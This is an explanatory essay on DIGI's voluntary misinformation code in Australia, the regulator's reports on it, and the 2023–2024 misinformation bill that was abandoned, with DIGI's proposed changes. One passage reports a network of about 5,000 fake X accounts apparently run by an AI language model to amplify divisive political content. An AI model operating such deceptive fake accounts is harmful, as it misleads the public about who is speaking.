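# DIGI and Australia's failed misinformation bill, 2023–2024

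## DIGI, its voluntary code and why the government proposed a law

The Digital Industry Group Inc. (DIGI) is a non-profit association that represents large online platforms in Australia. It wrote and administers the Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation (the Code), under which platforms volunteer to act against harmful false content and report on what they did. In 2023 and 2024 the Australian government tried to back such commitments with law. Its bill would have let the media regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), demand information from platforms, enforce industry-written codes and, mainly where a code had failed, set binding standards of its own. The government published a draft for comment in June 2023 (the 2023 draft), introduced a reworked version in parliament on 12 September 2024 (the 2024 bill) and abandoned it on 24 November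 2024 because it lacked support in the Senate.

Misinformation is, roughly, false content that may do harm. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads to deceive people, or by deceptive means such as fake accounts. The exact wording became important once penalties depended on it, but these rough definitions are enough to understand how the Code came about and why successive governments thought it insufficient.

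### An association with two jobs

In its submission of 18 August 2023 on the 2023 draft, DIGI (2023) listed its founding members as Apple, eBay, Google, Linktree, Meta, TikTok, X (formerly Twitter), Spotify, Snap and Yahoo. The submission is a lobbying document with 47 recommendations for changing the draft. DIGI represents the platforms in Canberra and also administers the Code, which some of them have agreed to follow, and it drew on its experience as administrator in arguing its case.

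Reset Tech Australia, a research and advocacy group, has objected to this arrangement, pointing out in its *Statement on our complaint against Meta* that DIGI relies on membership contributions from social media companies. The point is fair, though Reset Tech made it just after the Code's complaints committee, whose members are independent of DIGI, had dismissed its complaint about Meta. When the same committee ruled for Reset Tech against X, the group thanked both the committee and DIGI for their professionalism.

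Joining DIGI and signing the Code are separate acts, and the two lists overlap only partly. In August 2023 the Code had eight signatories: Adobe, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Redbubble, TikTok and X. Half of DIGI's ten founding members (eBay, Linktree, Spotify, Snap and Yahoo) had not signed. A marketplace like eBay perhaps has little misinformation to manage. Snap's absence is harder to explain, since its Snapchat app has about eight million monthly users in Australia.

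### From a mandatory code to a voluntary one

The Code goes back to a broader inquiry, the Digital Platforms Inquiry. In December 2017 the then Treasurer, Scott Morrison, directed the competition regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), to examine how digital platforms were affecting consumers, businesses and journalism. The ACCC's final report is dated June 2019. According to the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's (2024) report on the 2024 bill, the ACCC wanted a code for handling complaints about disinformation, and a regulator with the power to obtain data from platforms and to recommend further action if their voluntary efforts did not work.

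The ACCC meant that code to be mandatory, but in December 2019 the government asked the platforms for a voluntary one and assigned the ACMA to oversee its development. The scope also changed. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2022) explained that the ACCC had left misinformation out to protect free speech, and had wanted an independent regulator to consider only complaints of serious public detriment. The ACMA argued for covering misinformation too, with a low threshold and more freedom for platforms in how they responded, because honest error and deceit are often hard to tell apart in practice.

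DIGI's first draft of the Code covered only disinformation. DIGI added misinformation after a public consultation and launched the Code on 22 February 2021. The Code was broader than the compulsory one the ACCC had proposed, but it was voluntary. Its breadth mattered little while nobody could enforce it, but became much more contentious when the government proposed to make codes this broad enforceable. DIGI then argued that enforceable codes should cover only disinformation.

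### How the Code works

The Code sets outcomes and lets each signatory choose measures in proportion to the risk on its service. Two of its seven commitments are mandatory for all signatories. The first requires them to publish and apply policies on misinformation and disinformation, let users report content that breaks those policies, and use measures that reduce the spread and visibility of such content. The second requires a transparency report each year.

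Signatories choose among the remaining five according to their business:

- dealing with disinformation in paid content;
- acting against bots and fake accounts;
- helping users see where news and factual information comes from;
- openness about political advertising;
- working with universities and other researchers.

Twitch, the live-streaming service, signed up in February 2024 to everything except the outcome on political advertising, because it does not carry political ads.

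The platforms, not DIGI, decide whether a given post is false, using their own policies. The Code covers whether those policies exist and operate. An independent reviewer assesses the platforms' transparency reports and writes guidelines for those reports. In October 2021, DIGI set up an independent three-person sub-committee to handle complaints. In BusinessLIVE's *Big Tech-backed group launches misinformation adjudication panel in Australia* (2021), DIGI's managing director, Sunita Bose, described the sub-committee as a way to add expert oversight and public accountability. The public can complain through a portal on DIGI's website, and DIGI passes eligible complaints to the sub-committee. The heaviest penalty available is removing a company from the list of signatories.

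DIGI made its main revision to the Code in December 2022, after a review. The original Code expected platforms to act only where content threatened harm that was both "serious" and "imminent". Gizmodo Australia reported that DIGI changed this test to a "serious and credible" threat of harm. The ACMA had criticised the original test in its June 2021 report because a platform could comply in full while ignoring material that wears down trust in public institutions or community cohesion over years, according to the report's summary, reproduced in Barnold Law's *Disinfo* (2022). It welcomed the new wording because it better captured harm that accumulates. DIGI also eased the reporting rules for smaller platforms and added an outcome on transparency about recommender systems, the software that selects what users see.

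The Code still did not cover messaging services. The ACMA had wanted the Code to include those used to broadcast to large groups, with protections for private messages, and said it was "particularly disappointed" that they remained excluded.

### What the ACMA found

The ACMA reported to the government on the Code in June 2021, July 2023 and September 2024. Some of its criticisms, such as the one about the harm threshold, led to changes. The criticism that persisted through all three reports was that nobody could judge from the platforms' figures whether the Code was working.

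According to the June 2021 report, Facebook removed more than 110,000 pieces of COVID-related misinformation from Australian accounts in 2020, while Twitter removed 50 pieces under its COVID policy in the second half of that year. It is impossible to tell from these figures whether Twitter had less misinformation, a narrower policy or less interest in looking. The ACMA asked the platforms to adopt key performance indicators, which are fixed measures of progress, first for each service and then across the industry. It thought it was too early to judge the Code's overall effect, but recommended that the government give it powers to gather information, along with reserve powers to register and enforce codes and set standards.

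Two years later, ACMA was blunter, writing in its July 2023 report that the transparency reports were "not working to provide transparency" (quoted in InnovationAus' *Big Tech misinformation reports ‘not working’*). Users still could not find out which outcomes a given company had committed to. Twitter supplied less data than in either earlier round and was the only signatory to publish no figure for content it had removed in Australia. ACMA (2023) also wanted the industry to reconsider whether the Code could adapt quickly to new technology such as generative AI.

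The most detailed criticism is in ACMA's *Digital platforms’ efforts under voluntary arrangements to combat misinformation and disinformation* (2024), which appeared in the month the government introduced the 2024 bill. ACMA tried to trace trends across every transparency report since 2021. TikTok reported removing 15,702 videos in Australia for misinformation in 2022 and 28,511 in 2023. It broke down the 2022 total by type, and more than nine in ten of the videos concerned medical claims. It gave no breakdown for 2023, the year of the referendum on an Indigenous Voice to Parliament, so readers cannot tell whether the rise was related to the vote. YouTube combined its misinformation removals with those for spam and scams without explaining why. Meta appeared to count only health misinformation.

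The ACMA did credit five signatories with describing what they did before the referendum, and Google, Meta and TikTok with beginning to report on AI-generated content, though Meta and TikTok gave no data on how their new labels for it performed. It found "no discernible progress" on performance indicators and had started drafting its own measurement framework. Its consultants, Moonshot, warned that outsiders could not feasibly verify the platforms' data.

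The Code's independent reviewer made much the same complaint as the ACMA, whose criticism might be discounted somewhat because it was arguing for its own powers. The reviewer called it "of considerable concern" that a major signatory still supplied only isolated annual figures, and also noted the lack of progress on indicators. I think the evidence shows that after four rounds of reports, nobody outside the companies could tell how well the Code worked, which is a narrower finding than that it had failed. This is a strong argument for a power to demand data but a weaker one for a power to write standards, which would need some evidence that the platforms' measures were themselves inadequate.

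### Who was outside, and how X left

The code also applied only to companies that chose to sign it. By late 2024 there were nine signatories. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple, Adobe, TikTok and Redbubble remained from the year before, and Twitch and Legitimate, which offers journalists an AI tool, had joined during 2024. The Senate committee listed some of the companies that had not signed, with their monthly users in Australia: Snapchat with eight million, X with 2.9 million, Reddit with 1.8 million and WeChat with 400,000. The ACMA could write to such companies but could not make them answer. When it asked ten platforms how they were handling misinformation about the referendum, Discord, Pinterest, Telegram and WeChat did not reply. In April 2024, after stabbing attacks in two Sydney suburbs, the ACMA sent questions to the signatories and six large non-signatories. X and Telegram were among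 those that did not respond.

X was an original signatory. Reset Tech's *Statement on removal of X's signatory status* reports that on 26 September 2023, weeks before the referendum, Reset Tech noticed that the tool Australians used to report political misinformation on X had apparently gone. X still had a policy against certain kinds of misleading content during a referendum campaign, but users could no longer report breaches of it. Reset Tech tried to contact X the next day and complained to DIGI in October.

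X said it would send representatives to the hearing but withdrew them with less than two hours' notice, citing ill health, according to Information Age's *X kicked off misinformation code for serious breach*. It lodged no defence and did not answer the sub-committee's written questions. On 27 November 2023 the sub-committee found a serious breach and revoked X's signatory status. The finding concerned only the missing reporting channel, not any particular content on the platform.

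DIGI had listed X among its founding members only three months earlier, so the case counts against the suspicion that the Code's enforcement would always protect DIGI's members. It was an easy test, though, because X offered no defence. A larger problem is that removing X from the list also ended its obligations under the Code to provide a reporting tool and a yearly report. In its submission to the Senate inquiry, the ACMA said that the Code's governance had worked, but that its strongest sanction also showed the limits of a voluntary scheme.

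### The road to the 2024 bill

The conservative Coalition government planned legislation before Labor took office and drafted the bill. The ACMA delivered its report in June 2021, and the government released it nine months later with a promise to act. In *New disinformation laws*, Fletcher (2022), then communications minister, announced on 21 March 2022 that the government welcomed all five of the ACMA's recommendations. The regulator would get information-gathering powers, and reserve powers to register and enforce industry codes or to make standards. Paul Fletcher planned to introduce the legislation in the second half of 2022, but the Coalition lost office that May. Labor later proposed broadly the same powers, and the Coalition, by then in opposition, came to oppose them.

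The new government took about twenty months to get from announcement to bill:

- **January 2023.** The communications minister, Michelle Rowland, announced that the government would legislate to give the ACMA new powers over online misinformation and disinformation.
- **25 June 2023.** Rowland released the 2023 draft. She intended to introduce a bill before the end of the year, as iTnews reported in *Gov could regulate responses to misinformation and disinformation*.
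- **June to August 2023.** Over eight weeks of public consultation the government received more than 24,000 responses, of which 2,418 were public submissions. Fraser and Murphy (2024), in *Communications Legislation Amendment (Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation) Bill 2024*, a digest for members of parliament, put the shorter comments at about 20,000. Freedom of expression was among the main concerns, and the platforms doubted that they could apply the draft's definitions.
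- **April and July 2024.** Rowland's department consulted industry and other selected groups on possible changes, and showed them a revised text in July.
- **12 September 2024.** Rowland introduced the 2024 bill in the House of Representatives.

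## What speech and which services the bill covered, and what DIGI wanted changed

The bill's definitions of misinformation and disinformation determined which content platforms' policies and systems might have to deal with, and which content the ACMA could demand information about. The bill imposed no penalty on people who posted false things. DIGI argued over almost every phrase in the definitions because platforms would have to apply them to enormous numbers of posts.

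Under clause 7 of the 2023 draft, a post was misinformation if it met four conditions:

- it contained information that was false, misleading or deceptive;
- it was not on a list of excluded content, such as satire and professional news;
- at least one user in Australia could see it on the service;
- it was "reasonably likely to cause or contribute to serious harm".

Disinformation had to meet the same conditions, and the person spreading it also had to intend it to deceive someone. *Combatting misinformation and disinformation in Australia* (2024), a summary of the 2024 bill by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, lists the same four conditions with some stricter wording.

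### Falsity and likely harm

DIGI objected that platforms often cannot tell whether a contentious claim is false when someone posts it. It cited the false account of weapons of mass destruction that governments, including Australia's, used to justify the Iraq war, and the question, still unresolved in 2023, of whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory accident or an infected animal. DIGI asked the government to limit the bill to information that was "reasonably verifiable" as false, misleading or deceptive, as DIGI's own Code did, and the 2024 bill adopted the phrase.

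The new wording deals well with the Covid example, since nobody could verify either explanation as false. It offers less protection to someone who disputed the weapons claims in early 2003, when several governments were presenting them as established. Fraser and Murphy noted that the government's explanatory memorandum listed expert opinion among the things that could help decide whether a claim was verifiably false. They cited constitutional lawyer Anne Twomey's point that experts disagree and a consensus can change. The bill also did not define "information", so it was unclear how much opinion and commentary it covered.

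DIGI had less success in getting the words "contribute to" removed. It thought they would force platforms and the regulator to make "crystal ball" assessments of harms that might be years away and have many causes. Nobody can trace a decline in trust in democratic institutions, for instance, to one post or one date. DIGI wanted the bill to require that the harm be foreseeable, as its own Code did.

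The government kept "contribute to". The Australian Human Rights Commission had also criticised the phrase, arguing that it and "reasonably likely" lowered the threshold. The 2024 bill added some uncertainty by letting the minister extend the list of factors that decide whether harm is likely, such as the content's author, purpose and potential reach. There was still a reason to keep "contribute to". Few people refuse a vaccine because of a single post, so a test that required one post to have caused the harm would miss most false health claims.

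### Which harms were serious enough

The 2023 draft did not define "serious". The government explained in its guidance note that the word meant "severe and wide-reaching impacts on Australians". DIGI wanted the bill itself to include nearly the same words and to require that the impacts be reasonably foreseeable.

The 2024 bill defined serious harm more broadly than DIGI wanted. Harm was serious if it had significant and far-reaching consequences for the Australian community or a segment of it, or severe consequences for an individual in Australia, so a bad injury to one person could be enough.

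The harm also had to be one of the kinds listed in the bill. DIGI suggested cutting the list to harm to the integrity of democratic processes and harm to the health, safety or security of Australians.

| Kind of harm | 2023 draft | DIGI's request | 2024 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections and referendums | Yes | Keep | Yes |
| Government institutions | Yes | Remove | No |
| Health | Yes | Keep, with safety and security | Yes, as public health, including preventive measures |
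| Hatred against groups | Yes | Leave to hate speech law | Yes, as vilification of groups or individuals |
| Public order | Yes | Leave off the list | Only imminent damage to critical infrastructure or disruption to emergency services |
| Environment | Yes | Remove | No |
| Economy | Yes, including financial harm to Australians | Remove | Only imminent harm to the Australian economy |
| Intentional physical injury to a person | No separate item | No separate item | Yes |

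DIGI made a strong case against protecting institutions from misinformation. The 2023 draft did not define them, and DIGI argued that they could include ministers' offices, government departments and even "federalism". Ministers might then complain before an election that online criticism was damaging trust in the government, and platforms and the ACMA would have to judge whether it was. DIGI also cited research that trust in government mostly follows how well people think it performs. It said parliament could amend electoral law if the electoral commission needed protection during campaigns. The government dropped institutions from the bill but kept elections and referendums.

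DIGI argued that the most serious environmental cases already came under health and safety, and that a separate category for the environment would involve platforms in censoring debate about climate change. The climate campaign group Comms Declare, in its *Submission* (2024), asked the government to add damage to the environment and climate to the harms listed in the 2024 bill. It said fossil fuel companies and their supporters were using digital advertising to mislead the public and delay action. That is a different problem from the one DIGI had raised, which concerned citizens arguing over the science. The 2024 bill covered neither kind of content unless it also threatened a listed harm.

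The government only partly accepted DIGI's argument that consumer law and planned rules on scams already dealt with economic harm. The 2023 draft would have covered, for example, a foreign campaign against local producers in favour of imports. The 2024 bill would have covered such a campaign only if it threatened imminent harm to the Australian economy.

Hate speech also stayed in the bill, as vilification. DIGI had pointed out that hateful speech does harm whether or not it is true, so a law about falsehood would cover only some of it. It also objected that the bill would regulate platforms but not the people who posted the hatred. Those are good reasons for a separate hate speech law, but they don't show that this bill should have left hate speech out. The government's example was a false story that incites hate crimes against the group it describes, and in that case the falsehood causes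 much of the harm.

### News and other exclusions

The 2023 draft excluded good-faith entertainment, parody and satire, professional news, material from accredited educational institutions, and anything authorised by a government in Australia. The 2024 version kept the exclusions for parody, satire and professional news but removed the one for government content. It also replaced the exclusion for educational institutions with one for anyone who reasonably spread content for an academic, artistic, scientific or religious purpose.

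The 2023 draft excluded professional news, which had to come from an outlet that followed a recognised media code, or comparable standards of its own, and was editorially independent of the people it covered. DIGI asked for the media's own codes to address misinformation in a way equivalent to the rules proposed for platforms, but did not ask the government to end the exclusion. It cited evidence that Australian news outlets had amplified misinformation, and a 2018 count by University of Technology Sydney researchers that found 14 separate codes for journalists and news companies. The 2024 bill did not change those codes.

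DIGI's Code dealt with news more precisely than either version of the bill. The Code did not treat professional news as misinformation, but signatories had to act when someone spread it as disinformation. The bill excluded news from its definitions of both misinformation and disinformation, so it would not have covered a network of fake accounts promoting a misleading news story.

Comms Declare wanted the exclusion narrowed to stop it protecting opinion articles. Parliament instead amended the bill on 7 November 2024 to extend the exclusion to community radio, as the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee recorded.

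### Why DIGI wanted enforceable rules for disinformation only

DIGI's most far-reaching request was to restrict enforceable codes and standards to disinformation. It accepted that the ACMA should also be able to demand records about misinformation, within tighter limits.

DIGI argued that disinformation and misinformation differ greatly in harm, and that a coordinated foreign campaign during an election is a much larger threat than a group of citizens who challenge orthodox views on Covid or climate change. People also disagree about what misinformation is, often along political lines, so surveys asking how much of it they have seen measure the problem poorly. DIGI expected enforceable rules to make platforms remove too much lawful speech. It quoted a 2022 report by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, which found little evidence that removing scientific misinformation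 would limit its harms and warned that removal could increase distrust of authorities. DIGI preferred more money for media literacy and fact-checking.

DIGI used the Iraq and Covid examples to show how hard it is to verify claims, but they also support limiting enforceable rules to manipulative conduct. Someone who doubted the claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003, or suspected a laboratory accident in 2020, could have been arguing in good faith. Under the narrower rules, platforms would have no legal reason to act against such people, whatever experts thought at the time. The 2023 draft would also, oddly, have exempted a government's false statement about the weapons but not a citizen's mistaken reply.

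Intent, however, has little to do with how much harm a false claim does. One of the government's examples was misinformation that leads people to swallow or inject bleach to treat a virus, which is just as dangerous when the person recommending it is sincere. Error and deceit are also hard to separate, as the ACMA had already argued, because sincere users pass on claims that deliberate campaigns started. DIGI's position would have left misinformation to voluntary commitments, and the government rejected it.

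It had some support outside the industry. In *Dissenting Report from Senator David Pocock*, the independent senator thought that giving accredited researchers access to platforms' data and eliminating bots would be more effective.

DIGI also proposed replacing intent in the definition of disinformation with "deceptive, manipulative or bulk, aggressive behaviours", a phrase close to the wording of its Code. It argued that platforms can't reliably tell what someone intends, but they can observe spam bots, false identities, paid accounts and other tactics for spreading content.

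Content that met the 2024 bill's test for misinformation became disinformation if there was apparent intent to deceive or, under a newly added alternative, if it spread through "inauthentic behaviour". The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Conspiracy theories… unproven health remedies… Assertions that election processes are being rigged…* describes this as using automated systems or coordinated efforts in a way likely to mislead users about, for example, how popular the content is or who is behind it. Inauthentic behaviour also included attempts to stop a platform from complying with the bill or enforcing its own terms.

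DIGI therefore got the test it could apply, but the bill also kept the one DIGI thought it could not apply. DIGI's own version left it unclear whether someone who lied from a single account under their own name, without trying to manipulate the conversation, would have been spreading disinformation.

### One post under three tests

Suppose that during a bushfire a resident posts that the fire has reached the northern edge of town, when it is to the south. The resident has made an honest mistake, and 40 people see the post.

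The post contains false information, falls under no exclusion in the 2023 draft and has more than one Australian viewer, so it is misinformation under the draft if it is reasonably likely to cause or contribute to serious harm. Its small audience counts against that, but the draft set no minimum audience, and potential reach was only one of several factors. If people might drive south into the fire because of the post, it could well be misinformation. Only the guidance note described the harm as "wide-reaching", which would have pointed the other way.

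Under the 2024 bill, the location given in the post must first be reasonably verifiable as false, which may depend on whether the fire service has published a map. The harm must also be one the bill lists. Disruption to emergency services fits best, for instance if residents block a road that fire crews need. Danger to one driver would meet the severity test but might not match any listed harm, since nobody intended an injury and "public health" awkwardly describes a road accident. The post would probably fall outside the bill, though the size of its audience would not decide this.

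The answer is clearer under DIGI's preferred test, which would not treat the post as misinformation. The error threatens people's safety, which was on DIGI's list, but a post with 40 views is unlikely to have a severe and wide-reaching impact on the community. No enforceable rule would apply either, because the resident did nothing manipulative.

If hundreds of fake accounts across the state repeated a false claim about which road to take, it could be disinformation under DIGI's test. The 2024 bill would also treat it as disinformation, without requiring proof of intent, if the likely harm was serious enough. The main drawback of limiting DIGI's enforceable rules to disinformation is that they would not apply if someone posted the claim honestly and 400,000 people saw it, no matter how many of them took the wrong road.

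In its submission (no. 79) to the Senate inquiry, DIGI acknowledged that the definitions had improved but objected that they could still cover a single post that hardly anyone saw. The 2024 wording still required only "one or more end-users in Australia". According to InnovationAus' *‘Secretive and dishonest’ platforms cop a Senate spray*, DIGI's policy lead, Jennifer Duxbury, told the committee that the definitions remained too broad and would make platforms "the sole arbiters of truth online".

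Fact-checkers, by contrast, thought the threshold was too high. Both criticisms can be right, because the bill set a demanding test for harm and almost none for reach. A post with 40 readers could qualify if it put one of them in grave danger, while a false claim about saving water in a drought could reach millions and fall outside the bill's list of harms.

### Which services the bill covered

The 2023 draft covered three kinds of service, and the minister could add others. Content aggregation services collect material from a range of online sources, connective media services let users interact, and media sharing services provide audio or video. The government's examples included social media, dating sites, podcast services and online marketplaces. The draft excluded email, text messages, and streaming services with no interactive features.

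DIGI thought these categories would capture many services that were unlikely to spread anything widely. The definition of aggregation could cover almost any website. A customer service forum might count as connective media, and a film subscription service could be covered because it let viewers leave reviews. DIGI wanted the bill to cover only services that publish users' content to a potentially unlimited audience and make it easy for that content to go viral. It took the idea of a potentially unlimited audience from the European Union's Digital Services Act.

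Limiting the bill to services able to reach the community would have suited some of DIGI's members, such as eBay and Spotify, but it was also a sensible condition given the bill's concern with harm across the community. The government instead wrote broad categories and let the ACMA decide in its rules which services had to keep records. That would have made it easier to follow misinformation to new services, but DIGI objected that parliament should make those choices. In 2024, Duxbury was still telling senators that the bill covered "a very large number of low risk businesses".

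DIGI had more success with search engines, which the 2024 bill put in a separate category, as DIGI had requested. In 2023 the government had grouped them with aggregators. DIGI argued that search engines are different because they index the web and rank results in response to a user's query, and that a separate category would allow suitable rules for each kind of service.

The 2023 draft protected the content and encryption of instant messages that only selected people could see, so a family group chat was private, but an open conversation on the same app was not. The scheme still covered the messaging service itself. For example, a code could require the service to teach users how to assess information, and the ACMA could ask how it handled complaints.

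DIGI found the protection unclear because a code could not include requirements that "relate to" the content of private messages, and nearly any measure against misinformation relates to content in some way. It wanted the bill to entirely exclude messaging services that worked like text messages or limited the number of recipients. That would have been simpler and better for privacy, but it would have denied the ACMA information about how those services handled complaints. The 2024 bill again protected private messages.

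### Bots, deepfakes and generative AI

The government meant the powers to cover AI-generated content from the start. In its 2023 guidance note, it explained that they would apply to misinformation however it was made, including deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). A person who programmed a bot to spread false information would count as the originator. A code or standard might require platforms to act against bots or AI systems that spread false information.

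DIGI was concerned with how people use AI to spread content. Its proposed definition of disinformation referred to behaviour "perpetrated via automated systems", which it said would cover the deliberate use of AI to deceive other users. The 2024 bill's test for inauthentic behaviour was similar. Bots posing as ordinary Australians would meet it, and a deepfake that misled viewers about who was speaking to them could too. But the content still had to be verifiably false and likely to cause serious harm.

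In August 2024 the Australian security company CyberCX described Green Cicada, a network of at least 5,000 fake accounts on X that an AI language model appeared to run. The accounts mostly amplified divisive arguments about American politics. Posts from fake accounts may state nothing false if they only repeat real people's opinions. Neither the 2024 bill nor DIGI's alternative would have covered such posts, although the Code has a separate commitment on bots and fake accounts.

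The bill did not clearly cover services that generate AI content. A chatbot that gives one user an invented answer did not fit easily into any of the bill's categories, though one that gathers material from the web might have counted as an aggregator or a search engine. In the explanatory memorandum to the 2024 bill, the government left open the option of adding generative AI services later.

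## The regulator's proposed powers over platforms and codes, and DIGI's response

The 2024 bill would have required platforms it covered to publish certain documents without being asked. The ACMA could also have made rules about records, demanded information, approved an industry code or written a standard. DIGI accepted the milder powers in principle. In 2023 it supported legislation to strengthen the ACMA's oversight of the Code, including a power to make platforms keep and hand over records. Most of its objections were that the ACMA would have to establish too little before it acted.

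### Duties to publish

Unlike the 2023 draft, the 2024 bill required platforms to publish the results of a misinformation risk assessment of their services, their current policies on misinformation and disinformation, and a media literacy plan. The plan had to explain how the platform would help users recognise misinformation and find out where content came from. A company that failed to publish a plan could face a civil penalty. Google thought penalties should apply only to serious breaches of key requirements, according to the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Proposed powers for the Australian Communications and Media Authority*.

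DIGI opposed the literacy plans altogether. It wanted the government to develop a coordinated policy with schools, vocational educators and universities, and expected "fragmented, inconsistent approaches" if companies did this work instead, as the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Transparency, integrity and compliance measures for digital platform providers* records. At the hearing on 17 October 2024, its representatives said that even sites collecting product reviews or information about road conditions and hobbies would need a plan.

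That objection was mainly about which services the bill covered. It is reasonable when applied to a small review site, but it doesn't justify exempting a large social media platform, because a school curriculum can't show people where on TikTok to check a video's source.

On 7 November 2024 the House of Representatives amended the bill to require platforms to publish a policy on supporting researchers' access to data. The amendments would also have let the ACMA make rules setting up one or more data access schemes. The government pointed to the European Union, which was already introducing such a scheme. Reset Tech had asked for access for researchers, and the Human Rights Law Centre, an advocacy organisation, had told the inquiry that platforms were not voluntarily giving Australian researchers the data they needed for independent review. But the amendments did not require the ACMA to set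 up a scheme, and until it did, a platform could perhaps have complied by publishing a very restrictive policy.

### Records and demands for information

Platforms would have had to keep records only after the ACMA made rules that named their service or class of service. Under the 2023 draft, the rules could require records of misinformation on the service, the platform's measures against it and how well those measures worked. Before making a rule, the ACMA had to consider users' privacy and whether it needed the rule for its functions. It could also require reports, at regular intervals or on request.

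If a platform broke the rules, the ACMA could warn it, direct it to fix the problem or seek a penalty. The maximum for a company was 5,000 penalty units for each day the breach continued. A penalty unit is the standard amount Australian law uses to set fines. At the 2023 value DIGI used, A$275 per unit, the daily maximum was A$1.375 million.

Fraser and Murphy explained that the 2024 bill extended the ACMA's rule-making power to risk management, media literacy plans and complaint handling. The ACMA's deputy chair, Creina Chapman, told senators that the regulator would want to know whether a platform had employed fact-checkers and how many complaints it received and resolved, but was "not particularly interested in what those complaints may be about".

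The 2023 draft also allowed the ACMA to require records of how prevalent false, misleading or deceptive content was, whether or not the content could do any harm. DIGI said this would in effect force platforms to monitor the truth of everything on their services, which it called impossible. Estimates from samples might have satisfied such a rule, but DIGI was right that the wording covered harmless errors, such as a wrong football score. It asked the government to confine these records to misinformation and disinformation, and to specify in the legislation how often the ACMA could make requests, how long platforms had to answer and how long they had to keep records. In 2024 it said the information powers "remain broadly drafted".

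The ACMA could also send a platform a written notice demanding information, documents or evidence. Under the 2023 draft, it needed reason to believe the platform had something relevant, and had to consider that it required the material for its functions. The maximum penalty for a company that refused was 40 penalty units a day, or A$11,000. Refusing for a year would have cost at most about A$4 million, which a large platform might have preferred to pay rather than disclose embarrassing figures. The ACMA could partly avoid this weakness by asking for the same material through its record-keeping rules, which had a maximum daily penalty 125 times as high.

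DIGI objected strongly to a separate power to question individuals. It warned that the ACMA could demand information from researchers, fact-checkers and freelance journalists, and that this might harm their cooperation with platforms. DIGI described the power as open-ended, but the draft limited it to information the ACMA needed to monitor compliance with a code, a standard or its own rules.

DIGI wanted the government to delete the power. The 2024 bill instead limited it to platform employees, content moderators, fact-checkers and people providing services to the platform. That met most of DIGI's concern, though fact-checkers were among the people DIGI had been concerned about. The news agency Australian Associated Press, which runs a fact-checking service, feared that platforms would stop hiring fact-checkers if the ACMA could make them disclose confidential information. The 2024 bill also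 dropped criminal penalties. Under the 2023 draft, a person who knowingly gave the ACMA false information could have gone to prison for 12 months.

### Industry codes

Unlike the voluntary Code, a misinformation code registered by the ACMA would have bound every platform in the section of the industry it covered. Snap had not signed the voluntary Code, but a registered code for services like Snapchat would have applied to it. Snap asked the government to require the ACMA to consider platforms' existing measures before requesting new codes, and said that complex regulation suits the largest firms because they have the largest compliance teams.

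An industry association could write a code on its own initiative and submit it to the ACMA. Under the 2023 draft, the ACMA could register the code if it required measures against misinformation or disinformation, allowed the ACMA to assess compliance and gave the community adequate protection. The association had to consult at least one consumer body and give the public and the platforms at least 30 days to comment on a draft of the code. The ACMA also had to consider whether the code would unreasonably burden political communication.

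The 2024 bill made that last test stricter. Fraser and Murphy noted that the ACMA would now have to be satisfied that a code went no further than reasonably necessary to protect Australians from serious harm. DIGI had wanted human rights impact assessments, which would have been a separate procedure.

The 2023 draft also let the ACMA ask an association to write a code when one was "necessary or convenient" to prevent or respond to misinformation or disinformation, or to address systemic issues. DIGI pointed out that the government's guidance note described a narrower power, under which the ACMA would act where voluntary efforts were inadequate and systemic problems made a code necessary. DIGI wanted the law to require a finding that a section of the industry had systemically failed to protect the community from disinformation.

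DIGI's reading of the draft was correct, although it left out a second condition. The ACMA also had to be satisfied that industry was unlikely to produce the code within a reasonable time without a request. That condition would have protected an industry already writing a code, but not one that was managing well without an enforceable code. In 2024 DIGI was still asking that the ACMA request codes only from high-risk sections of the industry that were not voluntarily taking adequate measures. The ACMA told the inquiry that it might request a code if large platforms stayed outside the Code, if complaints were going unaddressed, or if research found continuing public concern, which is a much easier test to meet than systemic failure.

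DIGI also objected to the time allowed for writing a code, saying 120 days was unrealistic and asking for 12 to 24 months. It had helped lead the development of eight codes under Australia's Online Safety Act, which had taken more than 20 months from the first regulatory guidance. The voluntary Code had taken 14 months from the government's request to its launch. In the draft, however, 120 days was the minimum the ACMA had to allow, and it could set a longer period or grant one later. DIGI's worry was still reasonable because the ACMA would decide whether to allow more time. The ACMA could also set interim targets, such as a preliminary draft within 60 days, and missing any of these targets could allow it to write a standard. The 120-day period remained in the 2024 bill.

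DIGI also could not tell what would happen to the Code. The draft said only that parliament intended industry to develop codes, so DIGI asked whether it should submit the existing Code for registration or expect to replace it. The Code would probably have needed substantial rewriting, since most of its commitments were optional and its results were hard to assess. The ACMA could have registered part of it, perhaps the two mandatory commitments.

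In 2024 the ACMA's evidence suggested that the Code would continue at first. The ACMA planned to keep working with industry on voluntary reporting, and Chapman said the regulator would probably assess platforms partly against the Code before deciding on "the next step".

### Standards written by the ACMA

A misinformation standard would have bound a whole section of the industry, like a registered code, but the ACMA would have written it. The 2023 draft allowed this in four situations:

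- an association did not deliver a code the ACMA had requested, missed an interim target or submitted a code that the ACMA refused to register;
- no association represented that section of the industry, and none formed after the ACMA gave at least 60 days' notice;
- a code that had been on the register for at least 180 days was wholly or partly failing to give adequate protection, and the association had been given at least 30 days to fix it;
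- there were "exceptional and urgent circumstances", and industry was unlikely to produce a code in time.

In every case, the ACMA also had to consider the standard to be "necessary or convenient". The 2024 bill kept the main structure. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the ACMA could make a standard if industry had not created a code or if the ACMA considered a code deficient.

DIGI wanted the ACMA to wait 12 to 24 months, instead of 180 days, before judging that a code had failed. If an association took the minimum 120 days to write a code and the ACMA registered it immediately, the draft would have allowed a replacement standard after about ten months. DIGI's two requests together would have extended that to two to four years. Six months is a short trial for new systems, especially if platforms report once a year, but four years is a long time to wait to replace a bad code.

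DIGI's least persuasive request about the ACMA's powers was for a different definition of failure. Under the draft, a code failed if it did not adequately protect the community. DIGI would have allowed a standard only where platforms had systemically breached the code's measures on disinformation. If every platform obeyed a code that was too weak, the ACMA could have replaced it under the draft but not under DIGI's proposal, even though industry would have written the code itself.

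DIGI's objection about consultation was stronger. The draft required an industry association to invite public comments on a code, but required the ACMA to consult only the relevant association, if there was one, before making a standard. Oddly, this would have given the public a clearer right to comment on rules written by platforms than on those written by a government agency. DIGI noted that online safety and telecommunications laws already required at least 30 days of public consultation on comparable standards.

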